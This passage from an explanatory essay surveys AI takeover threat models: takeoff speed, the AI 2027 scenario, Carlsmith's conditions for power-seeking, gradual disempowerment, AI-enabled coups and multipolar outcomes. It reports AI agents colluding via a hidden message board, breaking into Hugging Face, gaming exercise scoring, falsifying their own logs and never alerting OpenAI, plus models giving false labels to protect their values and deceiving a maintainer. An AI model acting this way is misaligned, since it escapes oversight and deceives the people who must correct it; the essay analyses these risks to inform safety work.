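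But an AI might not need to invent anything. Luuk accepts that a takeover could still be fast if it happened entirely in software, or if a sufficiently destructive system already existed and the AI needed only the authority to use it. Slow experiments would then delay the takeoff but give little protection once an AI was ready to act. Requiring human approval for critical steps might protect people better. In the software version of the simulation, ten such checkpoints cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because both had to wait equally long for permission. Checkpoints work only if the AI can't trick or bypass whoever gives permission.

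### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells the story of a takeoff month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 it has AI that programs better than any human. In August it has AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and in December it has superintelligence.

The story has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they race ahead, and AI advances from superhuman programming to superintelligence in nine months. The misaligned AI then spends more than two years helping to build a robot economy before using biological weapons to kill most people within hours.

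The dates were never the authors' median forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, thought at the time that superhuman programming would most likely arrive around 2030. By January 2026 the authors expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in about 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

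In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. It considered the scenario's predictions about the automation of programming in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario also put Chinese AI about six months behind the best American models, and the real gap was about seven. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the fictional company. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI.

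One of the group's methods for forecasting the automated coder extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed, now 1, doubles every five months. He expects the automated coder to arrive when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so it would arrive in the spring of 2028. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs, which come partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed. All the group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

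The AI Futures Project has also changed its takeoff model to include the time needed to train each new AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. *TasteVal*, however, suggests faster progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the group's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research taste would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive substitution, which assumes that the trend will continue and that their eight problems represent research at the leading companies.

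Events so far support the scenario's account of the years before the takeoff, but they can't yet support its nine-month takeoff, which doesn't begin until March 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder moved by about 18 months in one quarter, twice the length of that takeoff. If the automated coder arrives in 2028 or 2030 instead, the scenario will have been wrong about the date but could still be right about how quickly superintelligence follows.

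### Would there be any warning?

A slower takeoff gives people more time to see warning shots between the point when AIs can first cause a serious accident and the point when they can take over. Suppose that during this period AIs cause a visible accident once a year on average, at random times. The chance of seeing no accident is then about 78% if the period lasts three months and about 5% if it lasts three years.

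But AIs waiting for a better opportunity would try to avoid such accidents. If they avoided nine out of ten, the chance of getting through three years without a warning would rise to about 74%, almost as high as in the three-month takeoff. A slow takeoff helps much less when the AIs understand what would alarm people.

Waiting is also risky for a misaligned AI, because companies often replace their models within months and it may be replaced before it has a good chance of succeeding. It might therefore attempt a takeover early, with poor odds, and give people a useful warning. It would have less reason to act early if it expected its successors to share its goals. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AIs could "poison" the development of the next generation, which would be easier if AI did most of the research. The Claude models that gave false labels to protect their values in later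 models attempted something similar on a small scale.

People also have to recognise a warning when it comes. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity exercises in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident became public in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 in September. Someone who already feared a takeover could see the incident as an early version of one, but a company that sees only an exercise with poor security will improve its security and carry on.

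Outsiders might notice very little even in a slow takeoff, because companies use their newest AIs internally before releasing them. Research inside a company could accelerate for months while its public products improved at the usual pace. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. Governments could use these figures to detect a takeoff without waiting for an accident, but not to determine the AIs' goals.

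## Does an AI have to want power for people to lose control?

No, people could lose control even if no AI wanted power. An AI that seizes power needs a goal that power would help it achieve and the ability to plan how to get that power. But people could also hand one job after another to AIs that never planned to take power, or a small group could use obedient AIs to take control for themselves.

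### How much of an agent is it?

The AIs in Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios are all highly agentic, but real systems vary greatly in how agentic they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and grades a system on four properties: autonomy (how far it can act without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated its goals are), and generality (how many kinds of task it can handle).

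A system can have a lot of one property and little of another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but without tools it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. Today's software agents can run commands for hours without help, so they have more autonomy and efficacy, although somebody else normally sets their task. The paperclip maximiser would have the highest levels of autonomy, efficacy and generality. Its final goal is very simple, but reaching it would require an enormous number of instrumental goals.

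In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (August 2026), Fourie asks what kind of agent an AI is, rather than how much agency it has. The typology has three dimensions: whether the agency is moral or legal, whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human. Moral agency depends on acting from intentions. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions, as an adult does by signing a contract. The three dimensions give eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

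| Agent | Example | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human | A competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| Human collective | A nation held responsible for a war | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human collective | A corporation | Conventional | Contested |
| Individual non-human | An animal or an AI | Controversial | Controversial |

The chatbot, the software agent and the paperclip maximiser all belong in the bottom row, so the typology cannot show which is most dangerous. Fourie is concerned with who should answer for what an AI does. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fourie suggests that giving such systems some form of legal agency might one day supplement their developers' responsibility, but not replace it.

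Corporations and states are agents too, and people could lose control to them even if no single AI wanted power.

### What an AI needs before it will seize power

Carlsmith sets out the conditions needed for an AI to attempt a takeover rationally, meaning that it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to give it control. If any of these conditions is missing, the AI will not make this kind of attempt.

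| The AI must | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| be able to make, compare and carry out plans | it cannot work out how to take over |
| actually be acting on a plan | it may describe a conquest in answer to a question without trying to bring one about |
| stick to its plans | it gives up partway, like someone who resolves to go to the gym every day |
| consider plans that involve taking over | it misses the opportunity, like a thief with no conscience who never thinks of robbing the neighbour |
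| care about outcomes in the world | it has no use for power over the world |
| care about them for long enough | it has no reason to start a conquest that would finish after its deadline |
| prefer its best takeover plan to its best harmless plan | it chooses the harmless plan |

The first four conditions concern agency, the next two concern motivation, and the last concerns the incentives that the AI's situation gives it. Those incentives depend on how much the AI values control, how satisfied it would be without control, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get control, which Carlsmith calls inhibition.

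Suppose an AI values control at 100, obedience at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. If it had no aversion to lying or killing, it would attempt a takeover when its chance of success was above 60%. If such an aversion lowered the value of winning to 70, it would need a chance above about 86% (60/70). If the aversion lowered that value below 60, the AI would obey even if it were certain to win.

The value of control also depends on what would be left to control. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift but not want to rule one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI may also have other goals that seizing control would interfere with. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but they would have to leave their family for a month.

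Bostrom and Yudkowsky could mostly pass over these complications because they imagined an AI that could win easily and in many ways. Such an AI could find a route its scruples allowed and ignore the consequences of failure. Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument relies very heavily on this assumption. If an AI could realistically gain power only by hacking data centres, a fairly crude aversion to hacking might be enough to stop it.

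He also thinks the usual argument for a long time horizon is weak. Companies want AIs that can make money over the next year, which is a reason to expect AIs to care about the next year, but not a reason to expect them to care about the whole future of the universe.

An AI that fails to meet one of the conditions can still be dangerous. It might want only some extra computing power or slightly less supervision, and Carlsmith notes that much human power-seeking begins this way. It might also gain power without breaking any rules. One reader of his essay argued that an AI could sell its labour and buy a huge number of paperclips, which would be cheaper and safer than fighting a war against everyone else.

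Another reader replied with the example of the Neanderthals. Violence was harmful and risky for early humans too, and no one person controlled them all, but this reader thought their activities were still largely responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction. Scientists disagree about how much humans were to blame, but the example shows that one group can displace another without anyone planning it.

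### How people could become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI sought power. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because they cannot run without people. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but also simply because employers need workers and armies need soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

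The economy is the clearest case. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American economic output, and say that about 60% of output goes to labour, a share that has held steady for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human staff and human decisions will lose customers to one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. When people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which speeds up the change.

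People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they direct 90% of the spending in an economy and AIs direct 10%. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and the AIs' by 20%, after twenty years people will spend about 80% more, but their share will have fallen to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. People might get little warning from wages, which in the paper's simplified model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

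Ideas have needed human minds to spread, which has given people some protection from harmful ones. An idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them. AIs can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might outlast the people it harmed. An early and fairly harmless example of this kind of spread is Sydney, the emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. Even models from other companies could then reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

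Human culture might survive but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AIs to recommend, draft and explain laws.

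A bad economy can distort the state that might otherwise correct it, and a bad state can do the same to culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with their profits for decades. Even well-meant remedies can move the problem somewhere else. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, they will have an income, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what its citizens read. Giving citizens more control over the government would limit that power, but would make it easier for AI-made culture to influence the government by changing what citizens want.

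In this account, people can lose control without any AI disobeying anyone, so making each AI do what its user intends would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can meet their basic needs, but this could also create the dependence on the state that worries Kulveit's group.

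The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions, and many countries would enter an AI economy with such institutions too. But Norway's police and officials are still people who can refuse an order, and it is uncertain how long democratic institutions would last if AIs did their jobs.

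### A catastrophe made of smaller ones

Society might also break down before AI had replaced anyone completely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and the paperclip maximiser is one of her main examples. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which does little harm by itself.

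Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.

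Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a collapse would spread, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. The weakest part of the scenario is the step from a terrible crisis to a permanent one. Interconnection explains why a crisis might reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because economies and supply chains largely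 recovered from it.

In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit describes it, the economy and the state keep working but no longer need people. In the perfect storm, both systems stop working and neither people nor AIs are in control, so AI contributes to a catastrophe without taking over.

Kasirzadeh favours strict central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. She wants many organisations to guard against an accumulative catastrophe by watching different parts of society and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

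### Wouldn't people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts treat people too much like onlookers. In both, feedback makes matters worse and hardly anything counteracts it. But people have often resisted technological change. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

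Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects several futures rather than one worldwide slide into disempowerment. In some countries, people whose livelihoods depend on AI might defend it against a movement of people who had lost their work or independence to it.

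People might resist even before the AI they fear exists. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world. Similarly, a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A forecast of disempowerment could instead provoke resistance that prevents the disempowerment.

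The objection is fair, but it overstates what the two accounts leave out. Both include resistance, though little of it succeeds. Kasirzadeh describes protests, riots and citizens resisting surveillance, which governments respond to with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that strikes lose their force once employers can replace the strikers with AI, and that AI might let the police predict protests and break them up.

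Resistance may be most likely to succeed if it comes early. The screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still needed people to write their scripts. A strike works because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit's group expects people to lose this influence. Early on, however, wages might still be rising, and people would have the least reason to resist.

So the objection makes a smooth, worldwide loss of control less plausible, but it does not show that people would keep control in the end. Jedlička accepts much of this. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, a failed uprising can strengthen the people it targeted, and the gradual scenarios might unfold for years before anyone revolted. An AI might also attempt a takeover whatever the public did.

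### Is it still a takeover if nobody takes anything?

Clarke and Martin are inconsistent about whether part 1 of *What failure looks like* is a takeover. By their definition it is, because AIs with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions. But in their follow-up article they write that in this scenario "loss of control occurs without takeover".

They seem to use the word in two ways. Their definition describes how things end up, while the follow-up is about whether AIs overpower people at some point. In part 1, people end up without control even though no AI ever overpowers them.

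This is consistent with their doubt that AIs worse than people at planning could take control, since the AIs in part 1 plan well. But poor planning is a much better reason to think such AIs could not win a struggle for control than to think people would never hand control to them. Companies and governments can adopt a system because it is cheap and does its own job well.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. If every AI does just what its user asked, the AIs may have no undesirable goals of their own. The harm would come from the combined effect of their work, or from the goals companies and states use it for. Under a strict reading of Clarke and Martin's definition, this would not be an AI takeover, even if people lost all their influence. In Fourie's terms, people would have lost control to non-human collectives such as corporations, which the law already recognises as agents.

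Whether part 1 counts as a takeover affects the total risk assigned to takeovers. In the 2020 survey, AI safety and governance researchers attributed about half of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI to the three takeover scenarios. Without part 1, the figure falls to 32%.

It also affects what people look for. Developers could test every AI for plans to seize power, find none, and still be heading for part 1 or for gradual disempowerment. To detect those, they would need to know how many important decisions people still make and whether people could take back the ones they have handed over. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, what share of major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

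### When people use AI to seize power

People can also lose control to other people. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues warned that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to carry out a coup. Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed soldiers and officials, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse to help. A leader whose AIs could do their work would not need to persuade them.

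Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and the army or government might then adopt them without knowing. Or a few people could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

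If people used AIs to seize power illegally, it would not be an AI takeover, because people would still be making the most important decisions. The AIs would need to be good at planning but would not need ambition, since the people giving the orders would supply it. Making AI follow its owner's intentions more closely, the usual remedy for a paperclip maximiser, could make matters worse in this case. A safer AI would also refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and its developers would have to make sure nobody could secretly remove that refusal.

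A human coup that relied on AIs could still turn into an AI takeover. The leader would have to trust the AIs with weapons and government offices, and would have few people left who could keep the AIs in check. Handing over power as ordered would be some evidence that the AIs were obedient, but if they kept it, the leader would be unable to take it back.

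## Would one AI take over, or many?

A government that replaced its army with AI might have a hundred thousand programs running at once. Whether to count them as one AI or a hundred thousand matters most if some of them could gain by turning on the others. This question doesn't arise in the paperclip story, which has one machine with one goal, but AI companies run thousands of copies of each model, and several companies have models of similar ability.

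### What counts as one AI

The simplest case is a single program with one memory. A company can also run many copies of a model, which start out identical but work on different things and may share no memory. And different models, perhaps from different companies, can cooperate on a plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a story about an AI called Sable, which comes close to being a single process. A company called Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips at once, and the book compares it to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". In sixteen hours Sable has over a trillion thoughts, which would take a person fourteen thousand years if each were worth one English word.

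AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story replaced this unified mind with many separate copies because its makers wanted Sable to resemble today's language models, and to show that a dangerous scenario might not need any major breakthrough in how AIs work. Even the book's Sable doesn't remain a single process, though the helpers it acquires have no plans of their own. It breaks into Galvanic to make sure that the smaller model the company is deriving from Sable turns out as Sable wants. It also builds a specialist AI for biomedicine, which it deliberately impairs so that the specialist follows orders.

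The other test case is a real attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was running on several of its models. Some had accidentally received impossible cybersecurity exercises. While looking for ways to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one began leaving messages there.

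Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others.

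The swarm behaved more like one AI than like 1,200. Self-interest could explain much of this, since a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible exercise. But some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that the others could learn from. That looks like devotion to the group, although some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had less to lose.

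Whether copies of an AI stay united depends on what they want. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser have no reason to fight, because a paperclip counts the same whichever of them makes it. Either would shut itself down if that led to more paperclips overall. Two copies of an AI that wants reward for *itself* have competing goals, even though their programs are identical. Counting the sides in a possible conflict is therefore more useful for predicting a takeover than counting copies, since even a million copies can be on the same side.

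### How a lead becomes decisive

An AI that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to get further ahead, as in the soft takeoff scenario. Being able to copy itself makes this easier. If its goal is something like making paperclips, its copies will share that goal, so it doesn't have to recruit followers and keep them loyal as a human conqueror does.

But a lead is a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder can use it before the others are able to protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, turn this into a simple model. It has two AIs, and the one that develops first attacks as soon as it can. Three lengths of time determine the result:

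- A, the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack
- D, the time the other AI needs to prepare a defence
- L, the lag, or how far the second AI's development is behind the leader's

The leading AI wins if A < L + D, where A is the time its attack takes, L is how far the second AI lags behind it, and D is the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, a second AI that lags by 15 days is ready after 25 days and survives. If it lags by 25 days, it is ready after 35 days, which is too late.

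The model assumes that an AI takes as long to become capable of attacking as it does to become capable of defending, so this time drops out of the formula. Preparing a defence as quickly as an attack is not enough, because the defender starts late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects this lag to be months and attacks to take days. With the probabilities they choose for this person, the chance that a single AI wins is at least 92%.

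They suspect that defence will often be slower than attack, at least in cyberattacks. Suppose a rival's software has 100 equally obscure flaws, and each side has time to find one. The defender repairs the flaw it finds, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found a different one. If the defender has time to repair 99 of the flaws, there is a 99% chance that the one the attacker found has been repaired. More effort on both sides can therefore shift the advantage from attack to defence.

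Under the model, a lag of a few months can be much more dangerous than it sounds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) recommends assuming that other leading models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's best, and open-source models less than a year. A three-month lead would be ample for an AI that could disable its rivals within days, but it would matter far less if the AI first had to build a robot economy, as the one in *AI 2027* does for more than two years. A leader that needed 24 months and was seven months ahead would win only if its rivals took more than 17 months to prepare.

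The model also leaves out people, both as targets and as defenders, and every AI in it seeks power. In reality, a government that feared a rival's AI project could hack it or bomb its data centres before the rival's lead became decisive. The government would have to notice the lead in time, which might be difficult if the company running the project kept its best AI to itself.

### What is a one-year lead worth?

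If AI made research a hundred times faster, a one-year lead might amount to anywhere from one to a hundred years of progress at today's speed.

At one extreme, research speeds up but ideas and technology spread no faster than they do now. A rival that is a year behind stays a year behind, but the leader makes a century's worth of progress in that year, so a contest between them would be like one between the armies of 1926 and 2026.

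At the other extreme, everything speeds up equally, including copying, spying and hiring a competitor's staff. A gap that now takes rivals a year to close would then take them less than four days. Staying a year ahead would be as hard as staying a century ahead is today, which no company or country has managed.

For cases in between, suppose research becomes *a* times as fast and new methods spread *b* times as fast. A lead that lasts one year today would last 1/*b* years, during which the leader would make *a*/*b* years of progress at today's rate. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10, today's one-year lead would become a lead of ten years of progress at today's rate.

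AI would probably speed up research more than the spread of its results. An AI can run experiments day and night, while a rival may have to negotiate for chips, get permission to build a data centre or persuade an engineer to change jobs. A faster takeoff therefore makes a single winner more likely, but nobody can calculate how much more likely without knowing how much faster results would spread. They could spread much faster if rivals also used AI to reconstruct each other's methods from their published products.

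### What keeps many AIs in the race

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the more companies work on advanced AI, the shorter the lag between each company and the next is likely to be, unless abilities grow in unpredictable jumps. They also show how having more rivals discourages a leading AI from attacking. Suppose it has a 90% chance of defeating any one rival, and the contests are independent. Its chance of defeating all five of five rivals is 59%, and its chance of defeating all ten of ten is 35%. These chances would be lower if it had to divide its resources among the attacks, but higher if all its rivals used software with the same flaw.

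An AI may also not know that it is ahead. Companies keep their newest models secret, so an AI about to attack would have to consider that a stronger one might already be preparing to attack it. This makes preparing a defence more attractive, because an AI without one could lose everything.

Published research, leaks and staff who move between companies all help competitors keep up. But a leaked copy of an AI may not compete with the original. If thieves stole a paperclip maximiser and ran it unchanged, the two copies would have different owners and run in different data centres, but they would still have the same goal. The thieves would have to retrain their copy to make it a rival, and they might not know that it needed retraining.

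Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to get well ahead. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book's story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic." But their case doesn't rest on this. The site's *Why did you pick this setup?* describes the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same ending, and says the book's earlier arguments, about how hard AIs are to align and how powerful they could become, "are what ultimately carry the case". If nearly every AI is misaligned and able to overpower people, having several gives people little protection.

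### Are many AIs safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be better off if many AIs shared the world than if one took over. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI wins, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With a large population of AIs, about a tenth will be on people's side. They compare people to small countries, which can have influence as members of an alliance.

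If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost 100%. Whether ten AIs are safer than one therefore depends on how many of them must be aligned to keep people safe.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance if each is 10% likely to be aligned | Chance if each is 90% likely to be aligned |
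|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | almost 100% |
| At least 2 | 26% | almost 100% |
| At least 3 | 7% | almost 100% |
| At least 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All 10 | one in ten billion | 35% |
| *For comparison: a single AI* | *10%* | *90%* |

If each AI is only 10% likely to be aligned, having ten is safer than having one when two aligned AIs are enough to protect people, but more dangerous when three are needed. If each is 90% likely to be aligned, having ten is safer in every case except the one where a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe.

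If defence is easy, a single aligned AI might decide the outcome by finding the flaws in the world's software and warning people about the other AIs' plans. If attack is easy, a single hostile AI would decide it, for instance by releasing an engineered disease that nine friendly AIs cannot cure in time. The blogger xuenay (2016) argues that each additional project trying to confine an AI makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If ten projects each independently had a 5% chance of letting their AI escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40%.

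The number of AIs can also affect how likely each is to be aligned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models. The 10% may therefore not be fixed. Ten companies racing one another might each take less care than a single company would, and xuenay observes that the more cautious ones may never release their AIs if a faster project dominates first. If racing lowered each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 4%, the chance of having at least two aligned AIs out of ten would drop from 26% to 6%. A single AI built with enough care to keep its 10% chance would then be the safer option.

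### When the AIs are alike

The table assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. This is unlikely, because companies train their models with similar methods and much of the same text, and many AIs are copies or descendants of one model. A fault in a shared method could affect every AI trained with it.

Suppose that ten AIs are built by one method, which has a 10% chance of working, and that they all turn out aligned or all misaligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 10%, and so is the chance that all ten are. Ten AIs are therefore exactly as safe as one, however many must be aligned to keep people safe. If it were equally likely that the AIs all turned out the same way or that their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 38%, and the chance that all ten were would be 5%. Similarity makes it less likely that there will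 be an aligned AI to rescue people, but also less likely that a misaligned one will cause harm in a world of aligned ones.

The swarm showed little independence. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of telling OpenAI, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000.

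Similar training is only part of the explanation. The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 1,200 were also self-selected, since they were the ones out of tens of thousands that had found the board and started using it. An agent more inclined to report cheating might have been less likely to look for the board.

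Models from different companies may be less alike. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, other companies' models were much less willing than Claude models to give false labels that protected Claude's values. This suggests that a company worried that its AIs will cover for one another should have another developer's model watch them.

### Would rival AIs check each other, fight, or combine?

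Rival AIs could keep each other in check by threatening to retaliate. An AI that attacks and fails may lose trading partners or come under attack itself. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving its rivals alone at 50. If failure would leave it with 40, it should attack only when its chance of winning is above one in six. That threshold rises to one in two if failure would leave it with nothing.

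This kind of deterrence protects AIs from one another, and people benefit only if some AI has a reason to protect them too. For example, ten AIs could maintain a balance of power among themselves while all using up the farmland.

People might still matter as allies. If two AIs each held 49% of the world's military strength and people held 2%, people could decide a war between them, and each AI might make generous offers for human support. People would have this leverage only while the AIs were evenly matched and unwilling to make peace. If one grew to 55%, it would no longer need anyone's help. People would also have to judge which AI would keep its promises after the war. xuenay calls the idea that humanity could play AIs with conflicting goals against each other "highly unobvious".

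A war between AIs could kill people even if neither side wanted to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the danger of becoming a "civilian casualty", and they admit that if long wars were likely enough, people might be better off gambling on a single AI. But war is wasteful, and most conflicts between countries end in a bargain. Two AIs that expect to lose a third of everything by fighting have good reason to divide it peacefully, as the AIs in Flash Economy do.

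A peaceful bargain between AIs could be worse for people than a stalemate. Copies of one model may trust each other more easily than they trust people, and AIs that can inspect each other's programs could check whether a promise is sincere. If they agreed to remove human control first and divide what they gained afterwards, people would face a united opponent. The agreement would not have to last, because a later conflict between the AIs would come too late to help people.

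Long-term competition may be dangerous even without a war or a conspiracy. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a stable mixture of AIs that compete and cooperate, and adds that they might keep copying themselves until they had used all the available energy. Evolution would then favour whichever AIs copied themselves most successfully. An aligned AI that used a tenth of its energy to keep people alive would grow more slowly than a competitor that used none for this, unless people could give it something in return or the AIs had all agreed on rules.

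### How AIs behave in groups today

The agents in the swarm sometimes restrained one another, using commands they had developed such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". When one proposed using its illegal access to contact a real person, another vetoed this as "social engineering", and the first obeyed. Another agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access. The agents never acted on such concerns to stop the attack.

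The agents tampered with the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that an automated check would search the records for cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

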